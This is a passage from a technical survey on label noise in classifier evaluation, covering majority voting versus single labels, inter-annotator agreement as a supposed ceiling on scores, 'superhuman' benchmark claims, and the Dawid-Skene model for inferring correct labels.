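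*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) shows that this is a general pattern. As long as annotators are right more than half the time on every item, uneven difficulty can lower the accuracy of a vote but never raise it. Above one half, each rise in $q$ adds less to the vote's accuracy than the last, so an item with $q$ above the average raises that accuracy by less than an item equally far below the average lowers it. With three votes per item, for example, going from $q$ = 0.8 to 0.9 adds 7.6 percentage points, while going from 0.8 to 0.7 subtracts 11.2.

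In this table, agreement is a misleading guide to the quality of a vote. Kappa, calculated assuming two equally common classes, is highest in the last column, where voting helps least. Annotators there agree on the correct label for the easy items and on the wrong label for most of the misleading ones.

The annotators in the last column never consult each other, yet their errors are strongly correlated. When one gets an item wrong, the item is probably one of the misleading ones, so a second annotator gets it wrong 65% of the time instead of 20%. A bad rule in the codebook, a shared shortcut or a model's suggestion shown to everyone can also correlate errors. Suppose that on 30% of items all the annotators follow the same cue and give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, and that they work independently on the rest. A vote of five is then right 90% of the time, about as often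 as a vote of three fully independent annotators, and no panel can do better than 94%.

### How much a larger panel raises the score

Resnick and colleagues calculate how much larger panels raise the measured accuracy of a classifier that is right on 99% of items, half of which are positive. In their noisiest scenario, annotators mislabel 20% of the positive items and 30% of the negative ones, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.25. The other scenarios have fewer annotator errors and so higher kappas:

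| Kappa between annotators | Score against one annotator | Against a vote of three | Against a vote of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 74% | 83% | 88% |
| 0.41 | 81% | 90% | 94% |
| 0.52 | 85% | 93% | 96% |
| 0.61 | 88% | 95% | 97% |

A reader who took 74% as the classifier's true accuracy would think it was wrong on about a quarter of the items, but it is wrong on only one in a hundred. Even at a kappa of 0.82, which many projects would consider good, the score against a single annotator is 94%. Scores based on a classifier's probabilities can be distorted more. Cross-entropy, for which lower is better, heavily penalises confident predictions that don't match the label. In the scenario with a kappa of 0.41, it is 0.08 against correct labels, 0.31 against a vote of five and 0.68 against one annotator.

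Resnick and colleagues suggest that a team could find the row closest to its own kappa to get a rough idea of how misleading its score is, but they warn that this also depends on the classifier's accuracy. Caution is also needed because their simulated annotators find every item within a class equally hard. The misleading items in the earlier example produced a kappa of 0.72. Based on this table, a team with that kappa would expect a 99% accurate classifier to score 97% or more against a majority vote of five annotators. It would actually score about 80%, hardly higher than against one annotator.

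### Choosing between two classifiers

People who choose between classifiers or rank them on a benchmark often need to know only which one is more accurate. Dorner and Hardt prove that, for this purpose, it is better to collect one label for each of many items than to use the same number of labels to take votes on fewer items. The result holds under fairly mild conditions when the total number of labels is large enough. Common practice is to take votes.

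Their setup has two classes, a budget of $T$ labels and two classifiers, one with true accuracy $A$ and a better one with $A + \varepsilon$. The team draws $T/m$ items at random, has $m$ randomly chosen annotators label each one, takes the majority vote on each item and picks the classifier that matches more of those votes. The aim is to find the $m$ that gives the best chance of picking the better classifier.

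Only items on which the classifiers give different answers affect the comparison. Score such an item $+1$ if the better classifier matches the reference label and $-1$ if the worse one does. The better classifier gains a point if it is right, the other is wrong and the label is correct, or if it is wrong, the other is right and the label is wrong. If all these errors are independent, the probabilities simplify to

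$$P(+1) = q\varepsilon + A(1-A-\varepsilon), \qquad P(-1) = (1-q)\varepsilon + A(1-A-\varepsilon)$$

The difference, $(2q-1)\varepsilon$, is the expected gap in measured accuracy. The factor that shrinks it, $2q-1$, also appears in the formula for measured accuracy. For a vote, $q_m$ replaces $q$, so voting brings the measured gap closer to the true one, but it also reduces the sample size.

Take classifiers that are 80% and 85% accurate, annotators who are right 80% of the time and a budget of 1,500 labels. A normal approximation gives these chances of a correct choice, counting ties as failures:

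| Labels per item | Items | Label accuracy | Expected gap | Chance that the better classifier scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 0.800 | 3.0 points | 98% |
| 3 | 500 | 0.896 | 4.0 points | 95% |
| 5 | 300 | 0.942 | 4.4 points | 92% |

The random error in the measured gap is roughly proportional to one over the square root of the number of items. Taking $m$ labels per item divides the number of items by $m$, so it multiplies the random error by $\sqrt{m}$. To make up for that, voting would have to enlarge the expected gap by at least the same factor. Single labels therefore win whenever

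$$\sqrt{m} > \frac{2q_m - 1}{2q - 1}$$

For three annotators, the right-hand side equals $1 + 2q(1-q)$. Its largest possible value is 1.5, for annotators who are barely better than chance, which is still below $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$. For annotators who are right 80% of the time, it is only 1.32. Dorner and Hardt show that the inequality also holds for every larger panel. Intuitively, voting discards information, because a three-to-two split and a unanimous five each become a single label, and the comparison treats those labels alike.

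The square-root argument compares upper bounds on the chance of error, and one bound could be looser than the other, so it doesn't prove the result. The proof uses Cramér's theorem, which describes how quickly the probability of an unlikely average shrinks as the sample grows. If an item scores $+1$ with probability $x$, $-1$ with probability $y$ and 0 with probability $z$, the chance that the better classifier fails to come out ahead on $n$ items is at most

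$$\left(2\sqrt{xy} + z\right)^n$$

For large $n$ it shrinks at essentially this rate. Dorner and Hardt show that, label for label, it shrinks faster with single labels.

The same bound gives the number of models a benchmark can rank. Suppose the best model is 85% accurate, its rivals are at most 75% accurate, annotators are right 75% of the time, and the benchmark should put the best model first with 95% probability. With 1,500 items labeled once each, Dorner and Hardt's bound guarantees this for more than 17 models. If the same 1,500 labels are instead used for majority votes of three on 500 items, the bound guarantees it for about three models.

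The theorem covers only large budgets, but Dorner and Hardt conjecture that it holds for budgets of any size. They computed the exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings, including test sets of a few items. Single labels did at least as well in every combination that met their conditions, apart from differences so small that Dorner and Hardt attributed them to rounding.

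### When voting is worth the money

Dorner and Hardt list several exceptions. If a team needs a classifier's actual accuracy, single labels introduce a large bias that labeling more items can't reduce. For example, a 95% accurate classifier scores 77% against annotators who are right 80% of the time. Correcting this bias requires an estimate of $q$, which single labels alone can't provide. Even for rankings, Dorner and Hardt recommend starting with several labels per item on a small sample, to find out where the instructions are unclear and whether the annotators suit the task, then switching to single labels.

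Another exception arises when items are expensive to collect. With annotators who are right 80% of the time, an item with three labels provides about as much information as 1.74 items with one label each ($1.32^2$). Three labels per item are therefore better value if a new item costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a single label. This may be true of scans of patients with a rare disease, which can cost far more than a radiologist's reading, but not of comments on a social network, which cost almost nothing to collect.

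The theorem also has two conditions that compare the items only the better classifier gets right with the items only the worse one gets right. Labels must be at least as accurate on the first group as on the second, and uneven difficulty must not reduce the majority vote's accuracy much more on the second group than on the first. Label errors can be correlated with the classifiers' errors as long as they don't favour the worse classifier.

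If the first condition fails badly enough, a larger test set makes things worse. Suppose that only the better classifier is right on 12% of items, where 75% of labels are correct, and only the worse one is right on 10%, where 85% are correct. The true gap is two points, but the expected measured gap is

$$0.12 \times (2 \times 0.75 - 1) - 0.10 \times (2 \times 0.85 - 1) = -0.01$$

With single labels, the better classifier scores a point lower than the other, and labeling more items this way would only make a team more confident in the wrong choice. Majority voting can help here because it brings the two label accuracies closer together. With five votes per item, the classifiers score almost the same, and with nine, the better one leads by about 0.9 points.

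The condition can fail, as in Dorner and Hardt's example, when the worse classifier had part of the test set in its training data. A classifier that has learned its annotators' habitual mistakes would have the same advantage. The condition could also fail without contamination if the better of two strong classifiers gets its lead from hard items, which are also the ones that annotators get wrong. That seems likely to become more common as classifiers become more accurate than the people who label their test sets. But voting isn't necessarily the better choice when the condition fails. Single labels still did better in two thirds of the combinations in which Dorner and Hardt deliberately broke it.

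Neither design works for items that most annotators get wrong. Suppose one classifier gets the misleading fifth of the items in the earlier example all right, another gets them all wrong, and the two do equally well on the rest. The first is 20 points more accurate, but it scores 12 points lower than the second against single labels and almost 18 points lower against votes of five. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that every item has a correct label and that annotators choose it more often than not. In effect, the correct label is the answer that most of the annotator population would give. If that isn't what a team means by correct, or if an item has no correct answer, picking the classifier that best matches the majority may not be the right goal.

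One of two further questions that Dorner and Hardt leave open is whether a cleverer scheme could make extra labels worthwhile, such as collecting two labels and asking for a third only if they differ. Two annotators who are each right 80% of the time disagree on 32% of items, so this scheme matches the label quality of a full vote of three with an average of 2.32 labels per item. But by the square-root argument, such an item is only as useful as 1.74 items with single labels. The same calculation favours single labels for any $q$ above one half, although it is not a proof.

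With more than two classes, the most frequent answer may have less than half the votes and can still be correct, because wrong votes can scatter over several labels while correct votes all go to one. With ten classes and evenly scattered errors, five annotators who are each right only 40% of the time will often produce a correct winner. Dorner and Hardt think voting could conceivably extract enough information from such labels to compete with single labels.

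### A vote that reverses the order

Resnick and colleagues constructed a case in which single labels rank two classifiers correctly and a vote of three doesn't. It has three groups of items. Annotators nearly always recognise the clear positives and clear negatives, but on the unclear positives they are right only 54% of the time. The first classifier is 74% accurate overall and the second 64%. In the table below, the last three columns give the first classifier's lead, in percentage points of the whole test set:

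| Items | Share | One annotator correct | Vote of three correct | True lead | Lead against one annotator | Lead against the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear positives | 20% | 0.96 | 0.995 | +6.0 | +5.52 | +5.94 |
| Clear negatives | 40% | 0.90 | 0.972 | −8.0 | −6.40 | −7.55 |
| Unclear positives | 40% | 0.54 | 0.560 | +12.0 | +0.96 | +1.44 |
| All | 100% | | | +10.0 | +0.08 | −0.17 |

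Against single annotators, the first classifier scores 0.6152 and the second 0.6144, which ranks them correctly. Against the majority vote, they score 0.6314 and 0.6331. Both scores are closer to the true accuracies, but the second classifier is now wrongly ranked first.

The first classifier does best on the unclear positives, but almost all of its 12-point advantage there disappears from the measured scores because the labels are nearly random. Voting barely improves those labels. It improves the labels on the clear negatives more, so more of the second classifier's advantage there shows up in its measured accuracy. The calculated ranking is also wrong with a vote of five, but correct with a vote of seven.

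This case violates Dorner and Hardt's first condition, since labels are less accurate on the items that only the better classifier gets right. Single labels do slightly better than majority votes here too. But a true lead of ten points has shrunk to less than a tenth of a point, and a team would need well over a million items to detect a lead that small reliably. Either kind of label can therefore hide a large difference between classifiers if that difference lies mostly in items that annotators find unclear.

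Resnick and colleagues found a similar reversal for cross-entropy, but only within a very narrow range of settings. They acknowledge that the differences in their examples are small and that nobody has yet worked out in general when reversals occur. They show that no fixed panel size guarantees the right order. Measuring how often real rankings change requires benchmarks with corrected labels.

### More items or more annotators

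*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) studies the same trade-off by simulation, and some of its conclusions seem to contradict Dorner and Hardt's. It looks at graded ratings, such as toxicity on a five-point scale. The researchers simulated annotators and two models, one whose ratings followed the annotators' distribution exactly and one with some added distortion. They then checked how many ratings it took to detect the difference between the models. With a fixed total number of ratings, it often helped to collect as many as 100 per item on far fewer items. Even with 1,000 items, they needed at least 25 annotators per item to get a statistically significant difference in mean absolute error.

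Whether more items or more ratings per item help more depends on the measure. Mean absolute error compares a model's average rating of an item with the annotators' average, so random variation in those averages affects the result, and more ratings per item reduce that variation. Homan and colleagues also tried counting the items on which each model came closer to the annotators. If one model's error on an item is 0.10 and the other's is 0.12, a small change in the averages usually doesn't change which model is closer. For that measure, adding items helped more than adding ratings per item. Accuracy is similar, because each item counts only as a match or a mismatch.

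Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulations to categories and found this pattern for accuracy. They fitted their simulator to real datasets and looked for the smallest total number of labels that could separate the two models. They did this for accuracy and for total variation, which measures how far the spread of a model's answers is from the spread of the annotators' answers:

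| Dataset | Classes | Best number of labels per item for accuracy | For total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2 | 1 | 120 |
| Offensive language across 21 countries | 2 | 2 | 140 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 3 | 1 | 80 |
| Tweets about jobs, first question | 5 | 1 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, third question | 12 | 100 | 240 |

In one illustration based on the toxic comments, Pandita and colleagues kept the total at 2,500 labels. The better model had the higher accuracy in 86% of simulations with one label per item, 70% with five, and 56% with 25. The simulations therefore agree with Dorner and Hardt about accuracy on tasks with few classes. Pandita and colleagues' broader conclusion, that adding annotators often helps more than adding items, holds mainly for measures that take account of the whole range of answers.

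The last row of the table bears on the question that Dorner and Hardt left open, as do tests on simulated data in which one class was more common than the others. In those tests, the best number of labels per item for accuracy was 1 with two classes, 2 with three, 4 with four, 10 with five and 80 with twelve. Voting seems more worthwhile when there are many possible answers, although the five-class question about tweets doesn't fit this trend.

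Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for practitioners, that the usual three to five annotators per item are often too few. That is true if a team wants to capture the range of opinion, for which Korn and Welty suggest more than ten. But three to five are probably too many if the aim is to rank classifiers by accuracy on a two-class task.

These simulations and Dorner and Hardt's theorem assume that the labels on different items are unrelated, although the same person usually labels many items and brings the same habits to all of them. If a test set happens to have a few unusually strict annotators, their strictness affects hundreds of labels. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured this effect by resampling real datasets with the annotators' identities attached.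 In the toxicity data, each group of annotators had labelled a batch of 20 comments. When the simulation kept those batches intact, detecting a difference in accuracy took 2,500 labels instead of 500. In the chatbot data, where all 123 annotators had labelled every conversation, even 50,000 labels weren't enough to detect the smaller of two differences that the researchers examined closely. Tests that ignore who gave each label can therefore make a result look more certain than it is.

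The follow-up also found that the best number of labels per item varied by dataset. One label was still best for accuracy on the toxic comments, but the best number was 40 for the chatbot conversations and 100 for the offensive-language data. These results don't necessarily contradict Dorner and Hardt, because the simulations use a different setup. Each simulated model answers every item as many times as the annotators do, and its answers also go to a vote, so more answers per item make both the models and the reference labels steadier. An ordinary classifier that always gives the same answer to the same item would not benefit in this way, so the theorem is the better guide for it. For a language model whose answers vary from one run to the next, the simulations may be closer to the truth.

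The number of items a team needs also depends on whether it wants a pass/fail decision or a stable estimate. *AltRA-Test* (2026) proposes a test of whether a language model can stand in for human annotators, using three annotations per item in its main experiments. Models that passed with 300 items had usually passed with about 100. The statistic used to decide the result needed more items to stabilize, especially on datasets where people disagreed a lot.

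A ranking can settle early even when many labels are wrong, since independent label errors narrow the expected gaps between models but don't reverse them. *Whose Gold?* (2026) warns against treating a stable leaderboard as evidence that the individual labels are reliable. It argues that with only six models, stability mostly reflects how far apart the models were to begin with. The annotators' identities had been discarded from two of the four datasets it examined, so nobody could check how much the results depended on who labelled the data.

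## Whether agreement between annotators sets a ceiling

A classifier that makes fewer mistakes than human annotators can match them more often than they match each other. If two annotators give the same label to only 75% of items, such a classifier can score above 75% against either one's labels. Researchers often treat inter-annotator agreement as the highest score a classifier could reach, which would wrongly imply that one scoring 75% has done as well as possible.

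Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of the claim that annotator agreement sets a ceiling in research on language processing. They quote six papers that state it outright, some by leading researchers, but none cites a source. A professional literature search service couldn't find one either. The belief has led people to do extra work. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, describe a team that collected new word-similarity judgments partly because programs had reached the level of human agreement on the existing sets, though those sets might still have been able to distinguish better programs from worse ones.

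### Why a classifier can exceed it

Suppose two annotators each label 80% of two-class items correctly, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 64% of items and both wrong on 4%, where they give the same wrong answer because there are only two classes, so they agree on 68%. A perfect classifier would score 80% against either annotator's labels, above their 68% agreement, because only that annotator's mistakes lower its score, while both annotators' mistakes lower their agreement.

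The classifier doesn't have to be perfect. If its errors are independent too, the amount by which its match with one annotator exceeds the annotators' agreement is

$$Aq + (1-A)(1-q) - \left[q^2 + (1-q)^2\right] = (2q-1)(A-q)$$

This is positive whenever the annotators do better than chance and the classifier is more accurate than they are. A classifier with 85% accuracy would match each annotator on 71% of items.

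The argument also works without correct labels. Suppose 70% of all possible annotators would call a certain comment toxic. Two of them picked at random agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, but a classifier that answers "toxic" matches a random annotator with probability 0.7. In general, if a share $p_k$ of annotators would choose label $k$, then

$$\sum_k p_k^2 \le \max_k p_k$$

because each $p_k^2$ is at most $p_k$ times the largest share, and the shares add up to one. The highest possible score against a randomly chosen annotator is therefore the largest share, averaged over items. That is never lower than the average agreement between two random annotators.

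Lasting differences between annotators can have the same effect. If a strict annotator marks 30% of comments as abusive, and a lenient one marks 10%, all of which the strict one also marks, they agree on 80% of comments. A classifier with a threshold halfway between theirs, marking 20%, agrees with each on 90%.

### Evidence from real systems and simulations

Boguslav and Cohen found 20 systems, reported in six papers, that scored above the agreement between annotators. The systems' tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting heart attacks from health records and spotting lies in courtroom recordings. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median score was 0.84. Because Boguslav and Cohen were looking for counterexamples, we can't infer from their results how common such systems are.

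Some of the comparisons also favor the systems, because researchers typically compare a system's F1 score with the annotators' kappa, and only kappa corrects for chance agreement. The two measures are nearly equal when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark phrases in a long text, but they can differ widely in a two-class task. With equally common classes, the 80% accurate annotators above have a kappa of 0.36, while the F1 of one scored against the other is 0.68, so a classifier no better than either annotator would appear to beat human agreement by a wide margin.

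Richie and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same measure for both comparisons. In their first simulation, two annotators classified items described by a single number, and a higher number made a positive label more likely. Each annotator labelled half of the 1,000 training items, and both labelled the same 100 test items. A logistic regression classifier trained on their labels had an average F1 of 0.67 against the annotators, who scored 0.58 against each other. On kappa, the figures were 0.35 and 0.16. Because both annotators followed the same rule, their test labels could equally have come from one person labelling the items twice, so a person's consistency with their own earlier labels isn't a ceiling either.

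The second set of simulations varied four things: how far apart the annotators' thresholds were, how consistently each annotator labelled, how much their judgments depended on information hidden from the model, and whether the model's answers were random or fixed. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. All eight failures involved hidden information. Seven were among the 27 combinations with random answers, and one was among the 27 with fixed answers. The model's lead grew as the annotators' thresholds moved further apart, as in the example of the strict and lenient annotators.

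Richie and colleagues chose the amounts of hidden information so that both outcomes would occur, so the 46 out of 54 does not estimate how often models exceed human agreement in practice. But the model also exceeded it in the case they considered realistic, with a kappa of 0.61, slightly different annotators and a little hidden information. They suggest the ceiling seemed real for so long because older models lacked much of the information people use, and so usually fell short of human agreement.

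Current language models often exceed the level of agreement between annotators. *AltRA-Test* draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with a model's label, and compares agreement in the mixed and all-human panels. The model passes if any rise in disagreement is clearly below 10%. With the default prompt, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairings. In 49 of those 71, agreement rose when the model replaced a person, so the model agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with one another.

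### What low agreement does tell you

Low agreement does usually mean lower scores, even for a perfect classifier. With two equally common classes, equally accurate annotators and independent errors, kappa equals $(2q-1)^2$, so label accuracy can be worked out from it:

$$q = \frac{1+\sqrt{\kappa}}{2}$$

A perfect classifier then gets these scores:

| Raw agreement | Kappa | Perfect classifier against one annotator | Against a vote of five |
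|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.16 | 70% | 84% |
| 68% | 0.36 | 80% | 94% |
| 82% | 0.64 | 90% | 99% |
| 90.5% | 0.81 | 95% | 99.9% |

The ceiling also involves a square root when the labels are ratings and the score is a correlation. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs. A single rating had a reliability of only 0.138, but averaging about 7.4 ratings per image raises the reliability to 0.54. The highest correlation a model could expect with that average is the square root of 0.54, or 0.74. The model reached 0.26, just over a third of that maximum. Using 0.138 as the ceiling would wrongly suggest that the model had far exceeded it.

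The table no longer applies if annotators share errors. In the earlier test set, annotators are right 95% of the time on four fifths of the items, but only 20% of the time on the rest, which are misleading. They agree with each other on 86% of items. A perfect classifier would match one annotator on only 80% of items, below the annotators' 86% agreement. A classifier that always gave the popular answer would match 92%, despite being wrong on every misleading item. On this test set, a score above human agreement would be a sign that the classifier was copying the annotators' mistakes.

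An estimate of label accuracy is more useful than agreement for judging how much a classifier can still improve. *TamilEOT* (2026), a dataset for detecting when a caller has finished speaking, records two sources of evidence for each label, which agreed on only 62% of the test clips. The paper estimates that 97.1% of the final labels were correct, based on a listener's check of 197 clips. Its best model scored 86%, well above the 62% agreement, and label errors were not what limited its score.

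Low agreement can also mean that the categories are finer than people can reliably tell apart. For *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision* (2026), an annotator graded camera images by how much cloud hid the view, then relabelled 232 of them three months later and changed 54% of the labels. But when both labels were visibility grades, they were at most one step apart in 94% of cases. The paper recommends reporting accuracy within one grade alongside exact accuracy, because a mismatch between neighbouring grades is weak evidence about the classifier's quality.

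The ceiling for scores against a single annotator depends on the share of people who would choose each label, which is hard to estimate from a few labels per item. If annotators would split 60 to 40 on an item, a classifier can expect to match a randomly chosen annotator at most 60% of the time. But three annotators can only split two to one or agree unanimously, so the largest observed share averages 76%. Calculating the ceiling from observed shares therefore overestimates it.

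*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) examined how much this matters in GoEmotions, a collection of online comments labelled for emotion by an average of 3.4 annotators each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the lowest possible error was 26% when calculated directly from the shares of annotators choosing each class, and 39% after correcting for the small number of annotators. The classifier's error was also 39%, so it could improve by up to 13 points by the first estimate but not at all by the second. Some of the disagreement may have been carelessness, which adds further uncertainty. The only conclusion that held in all of Inoshita's checks was that at least a third of the classifier's error was unavoidable.

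### Bounding accuracy from agreement

Agreement between annotators can still put an upper bound on their accuracy. In *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu, Walder and Xu (2023) use agreement to test whether a model is more accurate than the average annotator when the correct labels are unknown. They calculate an upper bound on the annotators' accuracy and a lower bound on the model's, then check whether the model's lower bound is higher.

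For the annotators, they assume that one person is at least as likely to be right when another is right as in general. Two annotators agree at least whenever both are right, so their agreement is no lower than the product of their accuracies, $q_i q_j$. Averaging over all pairs of $K$ annotators, with each person also paired with themselves, gives a limit on their average accuracy $\bar q$:

$$\bar q \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i = \ell_j)}$$

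Here $\ell_i$ is the label from annotator $i$. The limit counts each annotator's agreement with themselves, which is always perfect, so it is loose when $K$ is small. Five independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time would have a limit of 86%. Xu and colleagues also use an approximate limit that leaves out these self-pairs, which would give 82% in this example. The approximate limit is safe if the labels come from interchangeable people drawn at random, but it can fail for a fixed group. For example, two annotators who are right 95% and 55% of the time have an average accuracy of 75%, which is above their approximate limit of 74%.

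The lower limit on the model's true accuracy is its measured accuracy against the vote. Xu and colleagues assume that where the vote is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the correct label as any particular wrong one. The model then repeats the vote's mistakes no more often than it gives the correct label where the vote is wrong, so its measured accuracy can't exceed its true accuracy. With two classes, the assumption means that the model repeats no more than half of the vote's errors.

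They call this a mild assumption because even random guessing satisfies it. They tested it on 100 images of coloured shapes, asking ten annotators which colour or shape was most common. When the annotators' vote on shape was wrong, the weaker of two models gave the correct answer 58% of the time and the stronger one 89%. On colour, both models were right every time the vote was wrong. But counting shapes has an exact answer, and these models had learned to detect objects in generated images. A classifier trained on labels from the same people who label its test set has far more opportunity to learn their mistakes.

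Xu and colleagues then applied the limits to published results on sentiment in film reviews and on SNLI, the language-inference benchmark described earlier:

| Task | Limit on average annotator accuracy | Approximate limit | Best model's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, five classes | 79.0% | 66.0% | 59.1% |
| Sentiment, two classes | 96.0% | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| SNLI, three classes | 90.4% | 87.9% | 91.9% |

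The best models on the last two tasks exceeded both limits. Xu and colleagues were over 99.9% confident in the SNLI result but only 62% confident in the two-class sentiment result. These figures account only for sampling error due to the size of the test sets, and they depend on the assumptions being true. Suppose 6% of SNLI's official labels were wrong, and the model repeated five sixths of those errors and gave the correct label for the other sixth. Its true accuracy would then be 87.9%, no higher than the approximate limit for the annotators.

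The models date from 2020 and newer ones perform better, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Even if they are correct, they show only that a model was more accurate than the average annotator. It may still have been less accurate than the best annotator or the annotators' combined vote.

### "Human-level" and "superhuman"

Claims that a model has matched or beaten people are usually based on comparing its score with a human score on the same benchmark. Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how researchers had calculated the human scores for SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems of the time outscored people on six. The human score came from a vote of five people on seven of the tasks, a vote of four on another, and the average of individual scores on a third. Systems were therefore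 compared with a group's vote on some tasks and with an average individual score on another.

The human scores also came from small samples. On a task of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0% on 100 questions, and the best of the five leading systems scored 92.4% on the full test set. The standard error of the human score alone is about three points, so the system's lead could easily be due to chance. Some of the answer keys were also wrong. For example, the answer given to whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel is "yes", although the passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. Declerck and colleagues concluded that the benchmarks established neither that the systems were superhuman nor that people were still better.

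Another common mistake favours people. If annotators are scored against a vote that includes their own labels, each of them has helped to decide the answer. Even three people flipping coins would each match their own majority vote 75% of the time, while a classifier flipping a coin would match it 50% of the time. With independent annotators who are each right 80% of the time, the advantage looks like this:

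| Reference label | Annotator who took part in the vote | Equally accurate classifier | Accuracy the classifier needs to draw level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of three | 84.0% | 73.8% | 92.9% |
| Vote of five | 81.4% | 76.5% | 85.6% |
| Vote of seven | 80.6% | 78.0% | 82.8% |

With three annotators per item, a classifier that is right 90% of the time would appear worse than people who are right 80% of the time.

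The remedy is to leave out one annotator and score both that person and the classifier against the others. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) does this for each annotator in turn and accepts the model if, after an allowance for its lower cost, it does better than at least half of them. Both comparisons have to use the same labels. Scoring the person against four colleagues and the model against all five would usually favour the model, because the larger vote is a more accurate reference.

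This comparison can support the claim that a model is as good as a typical annotator from that pool. To claim that the model is as good as a panel, a team needs to score a separate panel in the same way. The result can be reported as *rater equivalence*, the smallest number of annotators whose combined judgment scores as well as the model. To call a model superhuman, meaning right more often than people, the team needs correct labels from another source or assumptions like those of Xu and colleagues.

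*AltRA-Test* checked its results against a set of photographs with established labels, which annotators labelled correctly 94% of the time on average. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the annotators, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. That is reassuring for photographs of everyday things, which most people label correctly. The paper acknowledges that any test based on human labels is limited by biases that people and models share. It also advises against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2, because in simulations a model that answered at random could pass once agreement fell below 0.1.

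High agreement can also come from ignoring distinctions that people make. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a language model and a person judged fifty attempted corrections on a five-level scale. When the scale was reduced to two categories, the model agreed with the person more closely than a second person did (kappa 0.76 versus 0.68). But the model had never used two of the five levels, and on the full scale the second person agreed with the first more closely than the model did.

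Human scores also depend on the conditions under which people take a test. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 960 questions about images to people and to 20 models. People who saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question got 67% right, and 13 of the models did better. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got 81% right, and only six models did better. Of 101 reports introducing benchmarks of this kind, 52 gave no human score, and only one of the others stated a time limit. For one benchmark that depends on small details in large images, the published human score was 99%. Kang and colleagues' participants, who saw the images at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in, never got above 61% on a sample of its questions.

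## Bayesian models that infer the correct label

Giving careful annotators more weight in a vote requires an estimate of each person's accuracy. A team with no answer key can't measure this directly, but it can often estimate it from how frequently the annotators agree.

Take three annotators who sort items into two classes, make independent errors, and are each equally accurate on both classes. If the first two have accuracies $q_1$ and $q_2$, they agree on a share $a_{12} = q_1q_2 + (1-q_1)(1-q_2)$ of the items. Rearranging gives

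$$2a_{12} - 1 = (2q_1-1)(2q_2-1)$$

The other two pairs give two more equations of this kind, and together the three determine all three accuracies. For the first annotator,

$$(2q_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

Suppose the first annotator agrees with each of the other two on 59% of items, and those two agree with each other on 52%. The right-hand side is 0.18 × 0.18/0.04 = 0.81, so $2q_1-1$ is 0.9 and the first annotator is right 95% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for each of the other two, and none of these estimates requires knowing any correct labels.

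The models in this section apply the same idea to more classes, to annotators who are better at some classes than others, and to projects where each person labels only some of the items. For each item, they estimate the probability of each possible label. A team can use the most probable label as the reference label or score a classifier against the probabilities themselves.

### The Dawid-Skene model

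The Dawid-Skene model comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene developed it in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979) to estimate the error rates of people who compile patient records when the patient's true answer is unavailable.

The unknown parameters in their model are the frequency of each class, $\pi_k$, and a *confusion matrix* for each annotator. The matrix entry $C_i(k,l)$ is the probability that annotator $i$ gives the label $l$ to an item whose correct label is $k$. If the classes are "abusive" and "acceptable", one row of the matrix shows how often the annotator correctly labels abusive comments, and the other shows how often the annotator marks acceptable comments as abusive.

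The model assumes that, once the correct label of an item is fixed, the annotators err independently. If annotator $i$ gave item $j$ the label $y_{ij}$, Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the correct label is $k$:

$$p_j(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_i C_i(k, y_{ij})$$

The product runs over the people who labelled the item. Calculating it requires the frequencies and matrices, and estimating those requires the correct labels. Dawid and Skene got round this with the *EM algorithm*, which alternates between two steps:

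1. In the label step, treat the current frequencies and matrices as true and calculate $p_j(k)$ for every item.
2. In the parameter step, treat those probabilities as fractional labels and count. The frequency $\pi_k$ becomes the average of $p_j(k)$ over all items, and the matrix entries become

$$C_i(k,l) = \frac{\sum_{j:\,y_{ij}=l} p_j(k)}{\sum_{j} p_j(k)}$$

where both sums cover only items that annotator $i$ labelled. An item that is probably abusive, with probability 0.9, counts as nine tenths of an abusive comment and one tenth of an acceptable one. The steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

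The label step can overturn a majority vote. For example, of the three annotators, the one with 95% accuracy might label an item positive while the two with 60% accuracy label it negative. If the classes are equally common, the weight for "positive" is 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 and the weight for "negative" is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, so the item is positive with probability 0.152/0.170 = 0.89. At least eight annotators with 60% accuracy would all have to label the item negative to outweigh the one with 95% accuracy.

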